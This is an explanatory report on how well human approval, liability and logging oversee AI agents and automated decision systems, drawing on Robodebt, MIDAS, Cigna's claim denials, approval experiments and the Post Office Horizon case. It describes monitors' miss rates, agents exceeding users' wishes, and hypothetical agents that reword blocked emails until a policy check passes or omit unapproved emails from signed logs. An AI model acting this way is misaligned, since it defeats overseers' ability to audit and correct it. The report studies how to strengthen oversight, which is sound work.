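Michigan's MIDAS system made a similar mistake. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, and so attributed income to weeks when the person had claimed unemployment benefits. Unlike Robodebt, it also accused people of fraud, which requires intent. Failing to answer the agency's questionnaire within ten days could be enough evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

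The 93% error rate comes from the agency's initial review of 22,427 findings that no person had checked. By 2017 the agency had re-examined 40,195 such findings and reversed 85% of them. The 44% rate for findings in which staff played some part comes from another 22,589 cases.

Prior approval would probably have prevented most of this harm. The review upheld about 6,000 of the 40,195 automated findings. If caseworkers had checked all 40,195, kept every genuine case, and let through enough false ones to produce the same 44% error rate, Michigan would have wrongly accused about 4,700 people instead of about 34,000. This calculation assumes that the two groups of cases were alike, which is doubtful, and 4,700 false accusations of fraud would still be a scandal. But the calculation suggests that even mediocre approval can prevent a lot of harm when the software is bad enough, which counts against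 the fourth view.

A fuller audit trail would have changed little by itself, because the agency was able to reverse the findings once it looked. It lacked a reason to look earlier. Later review would have given it one, since a caseworker who reopened 100 findings in the first month would probably have found about 85 wrong. Validation before launch should have revealed the same problem. Unlike Robodebt, MIDAS failed by its own standard, since Michigan's policy was to penalise fraud and most of these people had not committed any. The fourth view therefore explains Robodebt much better than it explains MIDAS.

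### Who answers for an agent's actions

Making organisations liable for results avoids some of the dispute about supervision. If the insurer has to pay for its agent's mistakes, it can choose whatever combination of approval, testing and limits prevents them most cheaply, and lawmakers don't have to choose for it.

British regulators already hold the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for it. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's report on agentic AI, rejects the idea that agents are legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. An organisation may not fully control what its agent does, but it decides whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept. In October 2026 Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection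 Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the regulator also promised to intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm.

A small Canadian case applied the same principle to a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

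In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, an airline that is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers would very likely be responsible for an agent that cancels their bookings.

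Responsibility is harder to allocate when several companies are involved. ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026) summarises a paper by four British regulators on what they call the "many hands problem". One company may build the model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may use it on customers. The regulators still regard the deploying organisation as legally responsible for compliance. The customer can therefore pursue that organisation, which can try to recover the money from its supplier if their contract allows it.

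### Liability also needs records

The obvious reply is that liability comes after the harm. Robodebt ended in 2019, but the Federal Court didn't approve the second settlement until June 2026. It added A$475 million in compensation to the A$112 million of 2021. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are due to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. No payment can reverse the deaths. The money also comes from taxpayers, not from the people who designed the scheme, so it is unclear how strongly it will deter the next minister.

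Liability also deters too little if most victims never claim. Take the earlier example of 50 wrongful refusals a day, of which customers challenge one in ten. At $60 a claim, the insurer keeps $3,000 and later pays out $300. To remove the gain, the insurer must pay at least L/q per successful claim, where L is the loss and q is the chance that it has to pay for a mistake. Here that is $600. Ordinary compensation covers only the loss, so regulators would have to add fines or make the insurer find and repay everyone it wrongly refused. Even with Robodebt's publicity, only about 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

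Finally, victims need records to prove what happened. When the Federal Court approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, it saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made many thousands of documents public, including many that the government had not produced in the lawsuit. These documents supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. The records had not stopped the scheme, but they helped its victims obtain a second settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Moffatt's case was much smaller, but he won it with a screenshot of what the chatbot had told him.

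The organisation that would have to pay compensation usually holds the records, and it has little reason to keep those that would hurt its case. Lawmakers can change this by making missing evidence count against the defendant. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which covers software, lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. If the insurer's agent wrongly refused a customer $60, the customer could not use the directive and would depend on whatever records the insurer had chosen to keep or some other rule had required.

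## Do people who approve actions catch the bad ones?

Prior approval prevents little harm unless the approver notices bad actions. Researchers can measure this by planting errors and recording how often people stop them. In recent experiments with AI agents, people stopped between 14% and 60% of planted errors, depending on the task and what they could see.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

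The largest of these experiments involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these requests on several subscription plans with a classifier, a separate AI model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

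A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

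The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. At two minutes per claim, one of the insurer's 42 reviewers would reach the fiftieth claim in under two hours.

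Anthropic also found that its customers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users miss bad actions, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too. The contrast with plans is more informative, though people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they spotted a danger.

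Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, lists user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to remove the prompts. Among its business customers, users of the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company also designed the comparison and chose what to publish.

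The testers were not working on their own code, and a programmer who could lose a week's work may read commands more carefully than they did. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler.

Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. These figures matter because a guard that blocks everything will catch every bad command. In an earlier evaluation, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the agent, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic wrote then that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still advises customers to review changes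 to such infrastructure themselves.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. It examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the systems may flag the two kinds at different rates. If, hypothetically, they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, the company would find serious harm in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 automatic ones, which reverses the result. Users may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

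These problems don't seem large enough to turn 13.6% into a good catch rate, but they make it unwise to apply that number to a trained claims handler or a bank's payments team.

### Other tests of people who check agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave people more time and a better chance to investigate. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

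Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. An organisation may therefore learn nothing useful from asking its approvers whether they are checking properly, even if they answer sincerely.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the highest catch rate. Participants who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, which the prompts described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. The group blocked about 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

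Results varied widely between actions. Only 4 of the 34 people stopped the assistant from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 27 stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling. Presumably most people didn't mind the phone call, even though nobody had asked for it. People seem to be fairly good at refusing things they would object to, as long as they can tell from the prompt what will happen.

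Yan's participants also had more bad prompts to find, seven out of 18, compared with one in a whole session for Anthropic's testers. Psychologists have long known that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and have documented this in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. The students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when one image in ten showed one, and a smaller share when they were more common. The insurer's agent gets one claim in a hundred wrong, so its reviewers would be looking for even rarer targets.

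Adding reviewers may not help. If each reviewer independently catches a bad case with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is about 48.5% when p is 49%. Letting any one reviewer block the action works better, since two reviewers would then catch about 74% of bad cases. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches works this way. But reviewers who see the same rare errors under the same conditions tend to miss the same ones, so the true gain would be smaller, and two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one.

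Most of the participants described above were amateurs, students or paid testers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, about half of them software developers or engineers. Of all respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. People who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to do this as everyone else.

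Respondents who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use explains only part of this gap, though knowing about problems probably doesn't make people careless. More worryingly, people who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so it did not measure how many bad actions they let through.

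### Doctors, recruiters and loan officers

Professionals can miss most errors even in their own field. The closest medical equivalent to prior approval is a doctor checking a message that an AI has drafted to a patient. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in such drafts. The physicians did about as badly with missing information as with false statements.

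Doctors resist bad advice better when they make the diagnosis themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and to correct a wrong one in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate was higher among those in which it was wrong.

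*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a trial of an AI for lung pathology. The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong anyway, so the result does not show that they caught the other 108. But automation bias clearly does not make every human check useless. These pathologists could see the slide and knew how to read it, whereas a person approving an agent's command often sees only the command.

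The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose whom to hire or lend to, and received a payment that depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants who received the generic AI's recommendations that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

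Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked without AI somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women.

However, even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Participants overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and they followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched those preferences.

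These professionals constantly departed from the software's recommendations and still passed on its bias, so a high override rate does not prove that oversight is genuine. Regulators and courts naturally ask how often staff overrule the software, but to show that oversight works, an organisation needs to know whether they do so in the right cases.

Evidence from public offices is thinner and mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgment. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong far less often when staff were involved, which suggests but does not prove that caseworkers caught many errors.

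### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Approvers in these experiments had the chance to look at what they were approving. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, describes an approval process at an American health insurer that left doctors almost no time to look. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX software compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. It sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches.

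According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per claim. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

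Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. In a lawsuit by patients in California, its lawyers say the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which contains both sides' positions, Cigna says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It says they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

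In 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let others proceed, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate medical need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, would give them until March 2027 to argue about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

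Cigna's defence calls into question the value of the doctor's signature, even if the company wins. If a denial requires only a comparison of codes with a policy, the doctor adds very little, because the software has already made that comparison. If it requires the patient's history, a few seconds is too little time, and so is ten times the reported average. The public evidence does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, so a catch rate cannot be calculated from this case. It does show that doctors may give a decision little attention even when the law requires their approval.

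### What makes approvers better

Defenders of prior approval can fairly object that many of these examples show approval done badly, and that reviewers who had 1.2 seconds per case are not a fair test of the practice. Green would answer that an agency should have to prove its overseers can do the job. Research suggests some ways to help overseers do it better, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

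The main evidence for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions is Anthropic's data on the decline after 50 prompts and the much higher rejection rate for plans. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a related experiment in which 48 people supervised an agent through long tasks. They finished 13.5% sooner when they confirmed its work at selected intermediate points instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred this. These results do not establish that people caught more errors.

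Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not help much. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These participants saw ten prompts instead of the first group's 18, but they blocked about 54% of the bad actions, compared with 60% in the first group. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so a reduction from several hundred could still help.

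More time seems to help, but the evidence is indirect. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after they found it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts give in to wrong advice more often, though their errors were larger when they did. A minimum review time would rule out the practice Cigna allegedly followed, but would not by itself make reviewers think about what they approve.

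Programming skill also mattered in the same experiment. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An insurer should therefore choose approvers who know insurance, and not assume that people who use AI every day will supervise it well.

Approvers also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. Participants readily found a defect when an automatic test failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Wu and colleagues found that people who inspect diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes, were less likely to let through several kinds of sensitive action. By contrast, many permission prompts show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run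 setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of its 290 reports.

Explanations from the AI do not reliably stop reviewers from following bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The Joint Research Centre's professionals could see how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had affected an applicant's grade, but the generic AI still influenced their decisions. The insurer's reviewers would probably find the photograph and the policy wording more useful than the agent's argument for a refusal. They could also record a decision before seeing the agent's, as the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did, but that would use up much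 of the time the agent was supposed to save.

An organisation can keep approvers alert by mixing in seeded cases, whose answers are already known, and telling approvers afterwards how they did. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. A fifth of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of seeded images showing cancerous cells from a fifth to a half, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images as well.

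They also raised more false alarms. Even with the lower share of seeded positives, users wrongly flagged roughly 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. At a 10% rate, the insurer's reviewers would stop about 990 correct decisions a day while looking for 100 wrong ones. This may be acceptable if a false alarm leads only to a second look, but much less so if a customer has to wait another week for her money.

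The effect of a reminder may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one faultless task in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that seeded cases need to appear regularly rather than in a single annual exercise.

Finally, approvers need the authority to refuse, which is also part of the legal test of meaningful involvement. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate their users. They were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, which they could do without penalty. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests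 above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. In a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' organisation, a former reviewer recalled colleagues complaining that they could not do other cases properly in the four minutes the company listed for them. None of these studies varied only the approver's authority, so its effect on detection is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a person who notices a mistake but cannot refuse the action has not prevented anything.

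### What to expect from approval

The insurer's agent makes about 100 wrong decisions a day. Reviewers would stop about 14 of them if they performed like Anthropic's testers, 39 if they did as well as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and 60 if they matched the rate in Yan's. The insurer's staff would have training and real responsibility, which should help, but they would also see very few errors among long runs of correct decisions, which should make the errors harder to catch. If a manager assumed that they would catch 80%, that would be a higher rate than any of these experiments found.

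Approval should work best when there are few actions, the approver knows what the result should look like, and mistakes are easy to see. A payroll director at a company with 60 employees will probably notice a request to pay 600 people. The person who instructed the agent also knows what they agreed to. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, an error the user would have recognised if they had read the approval prompt.

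Approval is likely to work worst on plausible errors in a long series of similar cases. If the agent refuses a claim and confidently cites the wrong clause, a reviewer with two minutes will often approve the refusal. The case of the customer who reported her spoiled food late is of intermediate difficulty. A reviewer can easily notice her hospital stay, but only by reading her email. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, considers human judgment most important in ambiguous cases like hers.

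An employer can test which of these rates applies to its own staff. The insurer could add five past claims with known errors to each reviewer's daily 240, which would increase the workload by about 2%. With 42 reviewers, one day would produce 210 test cases, enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about seven percentage points. If the past claims look different from ordinary ones, the reviewers will learn to recognise the test. The article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

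If the insurer's reviewers caught near 14% of wrong decisions, they would spend about 24 staff hours for each one they stopped. At 60%, they would spend between five and six hours, which is still far too much for a $60 claim.

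## Can records show what an AI agent did and why?

If approvers miss many of an agent's mistakes, someone has to find them afterwards, and how many they find depends on the agent's records. A well-designed record can show what an agent did, but it is a much weaker guide to why, because the reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be what produced it.

### What firms have to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the logs are for spotting risks and substantial modifications, and for monitoring the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified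 it, but not for hiring, credit scoring or other high-risk uses. A lender might log the time and result of every credit decision and argue that it had complied, even if nobody could reconstruct a refusal from the log.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. None of these duties applies before December 2027. Six months is much shorter than the ten years for which a provider must keep its technical documentation, or the three years that German law normally allows for suing over a contract. A customer who sues in the second year could find that the logs of her case no longer exist,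 even though the provider still has the technical documentation.

In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokerage firms to keep communications about their business for at least three years. They must store electronic records so that nobody can alter them, or so that the system preserves every alteration. It is less clear which of an AI system's outputs count as records. In the podcast *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), three lawyers and an executive at the archiving company Smarsh say that regulators apply the existing rules. A chatbot's messages to customers are communications. Output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be a record, but a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be.

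An agent produces a lot of material that falls between these cases, such as search results, discarded plans and messages to other agents. Diana says that most financial institutions are accepting more risk than usual with this material because their lawyers do not want to hinder AI. Some firms keep internal chatbot exchanges for longer in ordinary storage, in case a regulator later decides that they were records.

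The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law against discrimination in lending, comes closest to requiring a record of why a decision was made. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the law through Regulation B. The CFPB's official interpretation requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Lenders must keep consumers' applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months.

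The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 said that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complex to explain. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could not pick the nearest reason from the Bureau's sample form if that was not the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

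The duty itself is in the statute and the regulation, and it survives. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) do not concern reasons for denial. An archived blog post, CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, still carries a notice that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons, although it refers readers to one of the withdrawn circulars. (A trade column by Liput (2026), *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" that says much the same as Circular 2022-03. The column may have confused the two, and a lender should not rely on it without finding the original.)

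### Five conditions for an audit

These laws require firms to keep logs and give reasons, but leave firms to work out what an agent's log should contain. The most systematic proposal is *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, an agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor then wants to know what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is genuine. Nian and colleagues derive one condition from each of these questions.

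The log must hold enough detail to reconstruct the agent's actions. If the agent queries a database, for example, the log must record the query and the data returned as well as the time. It must cover the whole run, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and contain whatever an auditor needs to decide whether the agent complied with the firm's policies. It must also make responsibility traceable from the user to the agent and on to any other agent or outside service involved.

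Finally, the firm must protect the evidence from tampering. Nian and colleagues' scale of protection runs from none, to logs that allow additions but no deletions, to hash chains and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. A signature lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that wrote them.

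Suppose the log in the email example shows only the database query and the sent message, but the agent had first tried to send a different email and a policy check blocked it. The agent then changed the text, and a person approved the second version. An auditor cannot tell from the two log entries whether the agent sent an ordinary email or reworded a forbidden one until it passed. If the firm requires a person to approve any email based on customer records, the log is consistent with both compliance and a violation. Nian and colleagues therefore allow a third verdict, undecidable.

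They also prove that if a rule depends on information the log never captures, nobody can decide from the log whether any action complied with that rule. Suppose the insurer forbids its agent to pay into a bank account that the customer changed within the past week, unless an employee approves. If the log omits the date of the last account change, an auditor cannot check this rule, or any other rule that uses the date, for any of the day's 10,000 claims. Logging twice as many events would not help, and adding the field next month would help only with later claims. A firm should therefore list the fields that each rule needs before launch.

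This works for rules that software can check, such as limits, required approvals and forbidden sequences of steps. The insurer's most important rule is that the agent should refuse only claims the policy does not cover, and applying that rule takes judgment. For such a rule, a log can at most preserve the email, the photographs and the policy wording so that a person can decide the claim again.

### What better logs would cost

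Nian and colleagues report that adequate logging need not slow an agent down much. They tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the firm's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and only 1% of delays exceeded 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the added delay. If the insurer's agent makes ten tool calls per claim, or 100,000 a day, the delays would total about 14 minutes of computing time a day.

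Besides the 8.3-millisecond delay, there is the cost of storing the records for years and paying someone to read them. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would interrupt about 1,200 of the insurer's calls a day, which would matter far more than the delay. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had selected them. It recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

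Nian and colleagues also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects for security flaws and reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept the model's input without checking it. They argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not examine any logs, and a project with dozens of security flaws could still have excellent logs. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The six projects also include research software that no insurer would use to settle claims, such as Generative Agents, a simulation of a small town.

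Nian and colleagues built all the tools they used. They acknowledge that they examined no commercial systems and have not yet fully audited a live agent. Their results make it plausible that a firm could keep good records cheaply, but give little evidence of how many firms already do.

### Intact logs with missing entries

Companies often offer a signed, tamper-evident log as proof of what an agent did. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026), who also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, explains why this is not enough. Zhao starts with a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the firm must specify the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, which records would settle it, who writes each record, and how to reach a verdict from the records.

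In Zhao's invented case, the claim is that a person gave prior permission, naming the recipient and the file, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Three systems keep records: the agent, a server that issues permissions, and the gateway that all outgoing mail passes through. For one email, all three records agree, so it complied. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server has no matching permission. Since the server's records for that period are complete, this email disproves the claim about March. For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the right verdict is "undecidable".

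Then the auditor counts. The agent's log is signed, the hash chain verifies, and it lists three emails. The gateway delivered four.

A signature protects only the entries that exist. If the agent never logged an email, the chain of signed entries remains intact. Zhao proves that this limits what the log can show by comparing two possible versions of the same month with identical agent logs, one in which every email had permission and one in which the agent also sent an unapproved email without logging it. Anyone who reads only the agent's log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they cannot validly conclude that every email had permission. A single well-documented exception can disprove a claim like this, but confirming it requires a record that the agent does not write and cannot avoid.

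Zhao constructed the case as a teaching example and has not tested the method on a real firm. A 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, provides a little experimental support. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The insurer already has an independent record of payments, because its bank lists every transfer. Refusals are harder to verify because they move no money. But the insurer's website records each claim when it arrives, so a daily check could match every claim received to a payment, a refusal or an open case. That would reveal claims the agent had dropped, but not refusals for which it had logged the wrong grounds.

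The difference between a click and a permission also matters when a person approves actions in advance. A log of 10,000 clicks on "approve" shows only that somebody using the reviewers' accounts clicked 10,000 times. If each approval is tied to a specific amount and recipient, an auditor can check that the agent did what the person approved, but neither record shows what the reviewer understood.

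### The Post Office and Horizon

Zhao's proof assumes that an agent may leave out things it did but never records things it did not do. Real software sometimes does record things that did not happen, as the British Post Office scandal showed. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices were convicted of theft, false accounting and similar offences, based largely on data from Horizon, an accounting system that the Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained.

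Horizon sometimes recorded transactions that had not happened. In October 2015, a user at the branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so the user kept pressing the key. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the accounts showed a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found more than 100 similar incidents from the previous five years.

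The law made such errors hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it does not. Subpostmasters had almost no way to get that evidence. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. In 2007, a court ordered him to repay about £26,000 and to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

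In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert transactions into those accounts, some of which would look like the subpostmaster's own. Horizon therefore recorded false events and also failed the conditions on attribution and protected evidence. In 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing most of the convictions, because reviewing them individually would have taken too long.

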